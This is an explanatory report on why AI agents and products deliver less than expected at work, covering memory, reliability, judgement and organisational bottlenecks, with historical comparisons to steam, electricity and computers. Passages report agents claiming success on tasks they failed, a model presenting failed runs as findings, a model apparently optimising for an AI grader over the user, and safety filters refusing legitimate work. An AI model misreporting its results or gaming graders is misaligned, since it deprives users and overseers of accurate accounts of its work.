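The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that the main thing missing from AI is the ability to get better at a job by doing it. Patel thinks people are useful less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model starts each session afresh, so Patel compared coaching one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student is sent away at the first mistake, and the next gets written notes on what went wrong, but no notes would be good enough to teach someone to play.

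Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar diagnosis that October. In Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*, he says the flaws of current agents include that they lack long-term memory and don't learn from experience.

One reply is that a model can learn without changing its weights, by keeping a record of its work in its context window. Second Thoughts doubted that this would be enough for large projects. A programmer who finishes one part of a system also understands the rest slightly better, and many such small insights may eventually lead to a new approach. If a separate agent does each part and then discards its memory, those insights are lost.

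Another proposal is to have copies of a model learn every occupation and then combine what they learned into one model. Second Thoughts describes two difficulties with this. The copies may have changed in ways that don't combine, and a copy that has worked as an accountant will know its clients' secrets.

Epoch AI has used a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether models learn from practice. In the default set-up, a model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its score is the better of the two (Epoch AI, 2026). In a longer experiment, the models showed no improvement over 30 games and stayed far below expert human players, according to Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Patel would have predicted this result. The scaffold gave the models the chance to learn, so their failure to improve suggests a missing ability. However, the experiment covered only one game,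 and Epoch AI published the result in July, before the newest models came out.

The distinction between facts and skills probably matters here. A model can read in a file that the finance director wants figures in thousands, and a product without such a file is hobbled. But no one has yet shown that a file of notes can make a model a better negotiator after 30 negotiations.

Patel's argument is also weaker for short projects. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold, even though models still didn't learn between projects. Developers had trained newer models to do better work without learning on the job. That is enough for a logo that a client orders once, but less adequate for a job that takes an employee a year to learn.

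### Knowing the organisation

A model can also fail because nobody has told it something that every employee knows. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang gives the example of asking an agent for a simple calculator. Most people would be baffled if the agent also built a crash-reporting system and automatic tests, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if the calculator were about to be released to the public. The request is the same in both cases, so the agent has to know what the calculator is for to get it right.

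The simplest remedy is to write down the surrounding facts for each project, which is a lot of work. ezyang also considers instructing the agent to gather the facts itself, as a senior engineer does after joining a company, by reading documents and code, taking on small tasks and talking to other teams. An agent can read whatever it has access to, but some facts are known only to people, who would have to answer its questions. The third possibility is continual learning, but even that would be slow, because an agent can't learn from a product launch until it happens.

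Most of this looks like a hobble, because giving the model the information changes what it can do, with no further training. Lau and colleagues had to spell out industry or firm conventions in their banking tasks that a banker with some experience might not need to be told. Products often give the model less information than the test did, since they may have no access to the files where such conventions are written down. They may also discourage the model from looking for missing information. A user who asks a coding assistant for a small change doesn't expect questions about the company's priorities for the next six months, so developers have little reason to make the assistant ask them.

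But the model still has to detect that something is missing and look in the right place. Mercor revised APEX-Agents in September to test this. Some of the information a task requires is now in emails and other files, such as a past document that shows how the firm prefers to do an analysis (Mercor, 2026). In the instructions, Mercor tells the model that the files and messages could hold such information, but the model has to find it. Better access won't help a model that fails when it already has access to the right email.

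### Reliability over long tasks

A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failure. Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to finish a job, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails the whole job if any step goes wrong. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

At 99.9% reliability per step, the chance of finishing a 100-step job rises to 90%. A slight improvement in reliability could therefore take an agent from failing most long jobs to completing most of them, and a forecaster who counted only completed jobs would see a sudden jump.

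The sum assumes that every error is final. In practice, a command that fails usually returns an error message, and the agent can try something else. What matters is how many errors survive to the end. If an agent makes an error in a share *e* of its steps, and notices and repairs a share *r* of those errors, its chance of finishing *n* steps becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^n.

With an error in 1% of steps, the results are as follows.

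| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Repairs matter more the longer the job is. In BankerToolBench, an agent may call its model up to 539 times in one task. If each of those calls had a 1% chance of ruining the result, an agent that didn't repair its errors would almost never succeed. The Bun port was a larger job, and one surviving error in every 10,000 lines would have left more than 50 faults in the program.

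Errors are not independent either. An agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong, while one that understands it may make no errors. If an agent gets every step wrong in one of 100 jobs and every step right in the other 99, its average success rate per step is 99%, and it finishes 99% of the jobs. With independent errors, the same rate per step would let it finish only 37% of 100-step jobs. Clustering therefore makes long jobs more feasible than the calculation for independent errors suggests. It also makes repair harder, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will check its work against the same misunderstanding.

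Agents often don't notice that they have failed. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test of business processes that run across several apps, such as updating customer records and notifying the right people. In one analysis, Claude Opus reported success in 72% of the tasks it had failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. A manager therefore can't rely on an agent's report that a job is finished. These figures cover only the failures that remained at the end, not the errors the agents had already caught, so they don't give a value for *r* in the formula.

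A single score may also not show how much a model's answers vary. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial spreadsheets and reports. If the questions were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would be right about 91% of the time on each attempt, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62. A user who asked each question once would get mostly correct answers, but would not know which ones to doubt.

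Reliability on real work may also be improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that agents inside these companies handle much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. Naam blames the messiness of real work, which would include missing context, vague requests and mistakes along the way.

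Unreliability is therefore a hobble wherever a good check exists and the product doesn't use it, because the model needs no new ability to run a test suite or compare a total with the bank's own figure. Without such a check, the agent has to judge its own work. Cuadron and Gupta recorded near-random verdicts on finished code, which suggests that agents still largely lack this ability.

### Judging what matters

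The clearest failures of judgement come from Epoch AI's research tasks. Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on their output too low, as any researcher might, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A good researcher would have wondered why, but Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This preference is especially damaging because a model that can't recognise the better of two reports will struggle to improve its own.

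More information does not seem to fix this. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic, they gave it many examples of Epoch AI's style, but it still crammed too much into the chart, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple one. The model also had the data and the tools, which suggests that it lacked the ability. Training is a plausible reason, since reinforcement learning is hard to apply where quality is subjective. *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), gu-log's summary of Ho's February experiment, makes this point about good writing.

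However, the two leading companies' models differ too much for this to be the full explanation. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but Fable is 17 points ahead on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Zvi also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If Astra learned from OpenAI's post-training to please a grader at the user's expense, some of its poor judgement is a hobble that different post-training could remove. That is a guess based on one reviewer's experience, but it would explain why Astra's score on Epoch AI's tasks did not change while its benchmark scores rose.

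Judgement is also improving. According to heeki's *moving faster than policy*, Anthropic reported in data from May that Claude still fell short at choosing which problems to work on, but that the gap was narrowing. Developers seem to be adding this ability gradually through training, and a company that needs it today can't get it by changing a setting.

### Using a computer

The third of Ho's tasks in February was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. Working through a web browser, Claude failed to download the document and then to select and copy the text. It began copying one paragraph at a time, which was very slow. After a restart, its new plan was to take a screenshot of every page and read the text from the images, and Ho stopped it.

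Claude could have handled the text as a file, but it couldn't operate the website. A direct connection between the document and the model would have removed the problem, so it counts as a hobble by the report's test. The Remote Labor Index has had similar hobbles. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the index's Linux desktop, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Agents working from the command line had to hand video projects to a separate Google model that often garbled on-screen text.

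Models have also become better at using ordinary software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Forty minutes is still slow if a person is waiting, but it matters less for a job that runs overnight. An agent doesn't need to use the screen if the software lets other programs read and change its data directly. Many older systems don't allow this, so what an agent can do in them is limited by how well it uses a mouse and keyboard.

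## Why do users and organisations get less from AI than it can do?

People who use AI at work usually believe it helps them, but their employers often see little benefit. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had any effect on their organisation's profit. Part of the shortfall comes from limits that makers build into their products. A larger part probably arises because AI speeds up only some steps in a job, while people do the rest at the old pace and also have to check the AI's work.

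### Limits in the product

Every answer from a model costs money to generate, so a company that charges a flat fee, or nothing, has a reason to limit how much each customer gets. It can cap the number of messages, keep its best models for people who pay more, or make the model think less by default, as OpenAI does with the medium setting on its GPT-5.6 models. In February 2026 the technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison, wrote that 90% or more of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. Evans thought OpenAI was introducing advertisements partly so that it could afford to give those users its newest and most expensive models.

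Cost affects companies too. About 20% of respondents in McKinsey's survey said that the running costs of AI had restricted their organisation's use of it. Many employees therefore work with a model well short of the best. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that people who use AI every day are more likely to pay for the strongest tools, while others use the basic one that comes with their email account.

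Even paying subscribers can't use everything AI can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) mentions abilities that the company offers only through its API, the interface programmers use to build a model into other software.

Many products also can't reach the material a job requires. In a 2026 survey of about 1,300 business leaders by the technology firm Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), 44% said important information was confined to single departments or scattered across documents, where AI could not easily use it. Only 9% said their company had agents that could safely coordinate work across its applications, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

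Developers hold back other abilities for safety. A filter that refuses hacking requests can also stop an engineer from testing her own company's network, and a developer that fears misuse of a new model may give it only to chosen partners. Preventing harm may well be worth the lost use, but that loss is harder to measure than the effect of a price or a default setting, because nobody records the work that a refused user would have done.

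### What typical users leave unused

In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, published in January, OpenAI tried to measure how much of ChatGPT its customers leave unused. It looked only at subscribers to the Plus plan, who all pay $20 a month, and counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A "typical power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many of these tokens as the median subscriber.

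Power users also consumed almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message. If both ratios describe roughly the same people, they sent a little over twice as many messages as the median subscriber and gave the model harder tasks. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical subscriber.

These figures show that people use ChatGPT very unevenly, not that the median subscriber is missing six-sevenths of its value. Someone who wants a recipe gains nothing from having the model reason for seven times as long. ChatGPT also determines automatically when to use reasoning, so the ratio partly reflects the product's design. Almost any product has a few customers who use it far more than the rest. OpenAI calls its measure an imperfect proxy but believes the true gap is larger, partly because the comparison excludes the more expensive Pro plan. OpenAI also sells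 ChatGPT, and the same document promotes a programme it offers to governments.

Its figures on individual features are easier to interpret. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for companies) at least once a month, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Their employers had already paid for these features, so price wasn't the reason they went unused.

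Some people also get less out of a model than others who use the same features. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with either ordinary materials or a language model. The model raised performance on average, but the gain depended on how well each person could draw out, filter and check its answers, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted it. People who were bad at this gained little, and some did worse than they would have without the model. Giving participants a map of the subject's main concepts narrowed the differences, so a better product or a standard procedure at work could probably make up for some missing skill.

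### Trials of people at work

The best-known trial found that AI slowed programmers down. In early 2025, METR paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

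Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it wrote. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the programmers knew unwritten facts about them that the model did not use.

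The programmers in the study mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for new or unfamiliar projects, where a programmer knows less and so has less of an advantage over the AI. They also expected that more reliable models, or better use of existing ones, would make AI helpful even in the setting they studied.

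METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, and this time the results suggested that AI sped programmers up. Among ten programmers from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) considers these results very weak evidence of how much AI helped, because programmers had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

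Withholding tasks can badly distort a trial. Suppose a programmer has 30 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 10 of them but makes no difference to the other 20, saving a sixth of the total time. If the programmer withholds the 10 tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit.

A survey avoids this problem, but it relies on people judging their own productivity, which the first trial's programmers did badly. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive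 dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project doesn't need one.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could examine public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

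AI's benefits are clearer in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents for a large software company while the company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

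The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and was far less capable than the Claude models that slowed METR's programmers. The product probably mattered more than the model. It showed agents short suggestions when they needed them, agents could accept or ignore each one at a glance, and the same kinds of problem kept coming up. METR's programmers, by contrast, had to explain unusual tasks to the model and then read long pieces of code.

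*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a newer customer service experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. An AI tool improved agents' interactions with customers but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

### What firms report

The broadest survey of firms, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%, according to NBER's summary of the survey, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

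Firms that use AI may still use it very little. The executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week, and a parallel survey of about 3,000 American employees found an average of 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what people got done in those 1.8 hours, their output would rise by only 4.5%. Agents also couldn't do long tasks for most of the three years.

The definition of productivity matters too. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, which rises only if a firm sells more or employs fewer people. If an accountant finishes the monthly report two hours early and spends the time improving next year's budget, the firm may benefit, but its sales per employee stay the same.

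Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They first asked directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They then asked how AI had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gave a gain of only 0.6%.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up with real improvements. The finance chiefs' forecasts fit this explanation, since the changes in revenue and employment they expect for 2026 imply a gain of 1.8%. But the finance chiefs may have overestimated what AI had done for them, as METR's programmers did, and their own forecasts can't rule that out.

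Later surveys suggest that company results were still lagging in the second half of 2026:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, May to July | 2,002 technology chiefs | 13% said AI had added significant value |
| McKinsey, August | Managers and staff at many companies | 37% saw some effect on profit, about the same as a year earlier |
| EY-Parthenon, November | 1,200 chief executives | 50% named AI as their biggest source of productivity growth; 16% had a clear, up-to-date view of its return |

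The Gartner figures come from NDTV's *Just 13% Of Companies Getting Real Return On Investment From AI* and the EY-Parthenon figures from the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *CEOs* (2026). The percentages aren't comparable, because "significant value" is a much stricter standard than "some effect on profit". All three firms sell advice to companies struggling with technology. One possible reason that gains might not reach the accounts is that other needs within the business absorb them first, as 23% of the chief executives in the EY-Parthenon survey said.

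In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) reports hearing similar accounts from executives in November. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Peck also cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who claims that AI has brought no financial payoff outside the technology industry. Slok's evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies other than the seven big technology firms. This doesn't establish the claim, because margins might have fallen without AI.

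### When AI speeds up part of a job

Much of the difference between fast tasks and modest results arises because AI speeds up only part of a job. Suppose AI takes over 30% of a job and does it five times as fast. That part shrinks from 30% of the original time to 6%, while the remaining 70% takes as long as before. The whole job now takes 76% of the original time, so a worker can do about 32% more (1/0.76 ≈ 1.32). If checking the AI's work takes another 5% of the original time, the job takes 81% as long and output rises by about 23%.

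In general, if AI does a share *s* of the job *k* times as fast, and checking takes a share *c* of the original time, output rises by

1 / (1 − s + s/k + c) − 1.

| Share of the job done by AI | Speed-up on that share | Checking, as a share of the original time | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 times | None | 32% |
| 30% | 5 times | 5% | 23% |
| 30% | 5 times | 15% | 10% |
| 30% | 50 times | 5% | 32% |
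| 60% | 5 times | 10% | 61% |

Making the AI ten times faster raises the gain from 23% to 32%. Letting it do twice as much of the job raises the gain to 61%, even if checking also takes twice as long. A product that gives the model access to one more system may therefore be worth more to a company than a much faster model. The original 23% gain disappears if checking takes 24% of the time the job took without AI.

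The formula assumes that the worker fills the saved time with equally valuable work and that the next person in the chain can keep up. The second assumption fails in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. Programmers who adopted all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside a programmer, and coding agents that work alone) wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more commits (bundles of related changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software.

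Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. Roughly, if AI's output becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers use only about 2.5% more of it per hour of human work. At that elasticity, even unlimited free code would increase the number of releases only up to a point.

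Developers of new software must also find users. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps had appeared in major app stores since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which explanation is right. The study also leaves out software that companies write for internal use, where finding customers is less of a problem.

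Testing records from CircleCI, which runs automatic tests for software teams, show a similar bottleneck. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that the number of test runs rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the version from which it normally releases software, fell by 7%. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years.

### Approvals, liability and incentives

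Further delays often follow after someone has checked an AI's work. A contract that an agent drafts in ten minutes instead of five hours reaches the customer hardly any sooner if it then waits eight days for a signature. In the TCS survey, only 10% of companies let agents make decisions in several parts of the business without a person's approval.

An IBM survey of 1,667 heads of AI seems to contradict this, since 48% said that agents already started and carried out actions across their workflows. But a person may still have to approve an action that an agent starts, and heads of AI may know of more projects than other executives, or describe them more favourably. 75% of the same group also said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI, according to Investing News Network's *75% of Canadian AI leaders surveyed say their organizations risk falling behind*.

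Uncertainty about who pays for a mistake can stop a project altogether. Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that banks worry about being liable if a rogue agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Anyone who might be liable further down the chain is "just stopping the activity", Hornby said. This caution can be reasonable even when the agent rarely makes mistakes, because a bank's loss on one bad purchase may cancel out the savings from thousands of good ones.

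Managers who see the need for change may lack the power to make it. Only 18% of the heads of AI in IBM's survey had full control over AI investment decisions. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, according to the Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a summary of research that a technology company commissioned. The few companies with large gains in McKinsey's survey were more likely than the others to have redesigned whole workflows. That doesn't prove redesign caused the gains, because well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and benefiting from AI.

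Employees have their own reasons not to pass their gains on to their employers. Someone who writes a report in half the time can ask for more work or keep the spare hours. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, so an employee might well keep quiet about the time saved. For others, the benefit is easier work. Some of METR's programmers said using AI took less effort, which is a gain to them but would not appear in any measure of output.

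### Are the tools good enough yet?

All of this assumes that AI products are useful and that people are slow to exploit them, but Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, suspects that the products are the problem. If people use ChatGPT only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day, Evans argues, talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that plainly meets a need. Many companies share this doubt. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, 42% of the firms that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025 said the technology was too immature, the most common reason, and 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it.

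If weak tools are the main cause, results should improve soon after better models arrive, even where nobody reorganises anything. The evidence for individuals fits this fairly well. METR's ten returning programmers went from losing time with AI to probably saving it within about a year, although practice may also have helped. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised releases by about 10%, and adding newer agents brought the total increase to 30%.

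The evidence for companies fits it less well. Models improved greatly between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of respondents who saw any effect on profit didn't change. This favours slow organisations as the explanation, though not conclusively. The share wouldn't rise if companies that already had gains made larger ones, and smaller companies had hardly expanded their use of agents.

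Unreliable tools also create much of the checking that slows organisations down. Agents often report success on tasks they have failed, so it is sensible for a manager to insist on reading everything. In the worked example, a more reliable model that cut checking from 5% of the original time to 1% would raise the gain from 23% to 30% without any reorganisation. Developers could therefore close some of the apparent adoption gap by improving the model or the product. Better models would do much less to change a bank's liability or an employee's reasons for keeping quiet.

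## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to raise productivity?

Steam took 80 to 100 years to have its largest effect on British productivity growth, and electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories. Computers took about 25 years to raise productivity, counting from the microprocessor in 1971, or about 45 counting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s. Economists class all three as general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy and need many further inventions and changes before they deliver most of their benefits. Some people used each technology profitably decades before national statistics showed much benefit.

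### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to British productivity. The method starts from this equation:

growth in output per worker = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker) + growth in total factor productivity.

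Total factor productivity (TFP) is the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as the growth left after accounting for extra capital.

Crafts applied the same reasoning to the engines in factories and mines. From 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from engines was about 2.2% of national income, so the extra engines added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved about £38 million on the 9.7 million horsepower in place by the end of the period. This saving was 1.8% of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year over 40 years. Together the two effects come to 0.14 points a year.

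Crafts's estimates for the whole period, in percentage points of productivity growth a year, are as follows.

| Period | Engines in factories and mines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830 because Britain had so little steam power. In 1830, steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, the same as waterwheels, and made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and farming hardly used any.

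Crafts estimated the delay at about 80 years in 2003 and about 100 years in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). These figures roughly match the start and end of the peak in steam's contribution, between 1850 and 1870. But railways account for two-thirds of that peak, and Watt's patent did not cover them. Engines in factories and mines made their largest contribution after 1870, so the delay for Watt's own kind of engine was even longer.

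These figures all exclude indirect benefits, such as larger factories that could be built in cities because they no longer needed a river. Crafts expects that counting these benefits would strengthen the case for a late peak, because the engine best suited to such factories didn't reach Britain until 1861.

### Electricity in American factories

Electric light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. But in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, the economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50%.

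Factory owners first used electricity without changing much else. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners kept the shafts and attached an electric motor to each section, an arrangement called group drive. This saved some energy, but every machine still had to stand where a belt could reach it.

The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and with less backtracking. They could build on a single storey with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. The whole change from steam and shafts to individual motors took place between 1880 and 1930, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

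*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) connects this change to a sudden rise in productivity. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 branches of manufacturing, as one would expect if they shared a common cause. Factories also needed less capital per unit of output in all but two of 17 industry groups, and the saving tended to be greater where electrification had gone further.

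Other changes besides electricity also raised productivity across industries in the 1920s. The United States had been taking in more than a million European immigrants a year before 1914, but the First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration. By the early 1920s, real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which would have raised productivity even in a steam-powered factory. The war had also held back investment, so some of the growth in the 1920s was catching up.

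Other countries got different results from electrification. In Britain, TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, although British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s. In Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s and then fell back to 2.2%. Electrification seems to have helped in all three countries, but it shouldn't be credited with the whole American surge.

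Britain and Japan also caught up quickly once they started. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By 1930 Japanese factories were more electrified than American ones, partly because many small workshops had never used steam power and could go straight to electric motors. David and Wright conclude that later adopters can avoid many of the first country's mistakes, so a 40-year delay there doesn't imply the same delay elsewhere.

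### Computers in the United States

The economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times of July 12, 1987, that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth picked up less than a decade later. Crafts gives these figures, in percent a year, for American businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in labour productivity | Part due to computers, software and telecoms |
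|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54 | 0.87 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43 | 1.79 |

By this measure, steam never contributed more than 0.38 points a year, and computers were already contributing more than that when Solow made his remark. Part of the difference comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for improving quality, but Crafts estimates that this adds just under 0.2 points. He had argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much from computers so soon.

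The rise in computers' contribution accounts for all of the speed-up in productivity growth after 1995. Of that rise, 0.56 percentage points came from businesses owning more computing equipment and 0.36 from companies getting better at making it. In the rest of the economy, growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed from 0.61% to 0.47% a year, when it should have sped up if businesses had also learned to organise their work better around computers. The late-1990s boom is therefore better evidence for the effect of cheap computers than for that of reorganisation, although some benefits of reorganisation may have been hidden or arrived later.

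The boom did not last, which suggests that a general-purpose technology can raise growth for a decade without raising it permanently. The economist Chad Syverson reports in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022) that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia, for example, output per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.2% a year from 2005 to 2021.

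### Why the gains came late

One reason for the delay is that old equipment can be worth keeping even when nobody would buy it new. Suppose a steam plant costs £6 a year per horsepower to run and £4 a year in repayments on its construction, while an electric plant costs £8 a year in total. Someone building a new factory should choose electricity, because £8 is less than £10. But an owner who already has a steam plant must make the repayments either way, so switching would replace a £6 cost with an £8 one. The owner should wait until the steam plant wears out or electricity costs less than £6.

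David and Wright consider this the main cause of the slow pace before the 1920s. Waterwheels lasted for the same reason and because they were cheap to run. Britain's water power nearly doubled between 1800 and 1870, from 120,000 to 230,000 horsepower, and began to decline only after steam had become far cheaper.

The price of power had to fall as well. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower of steam power cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. American factories could buy cheap electricity only after regional companies built large power stations and long transmission lines. The delay was partly political, because these companies first had to escape regulation by individual towns. Their prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917.

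Price cuts often depended on further inventions. High-pressure engines burned much less coal than Watt's, and engineers in Cornwall were using them early in the nineteenth century. But they didn't make economic sense in textile mills until a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. For the same work, Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal, a mid-century high-pressure engine about 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth century 2.

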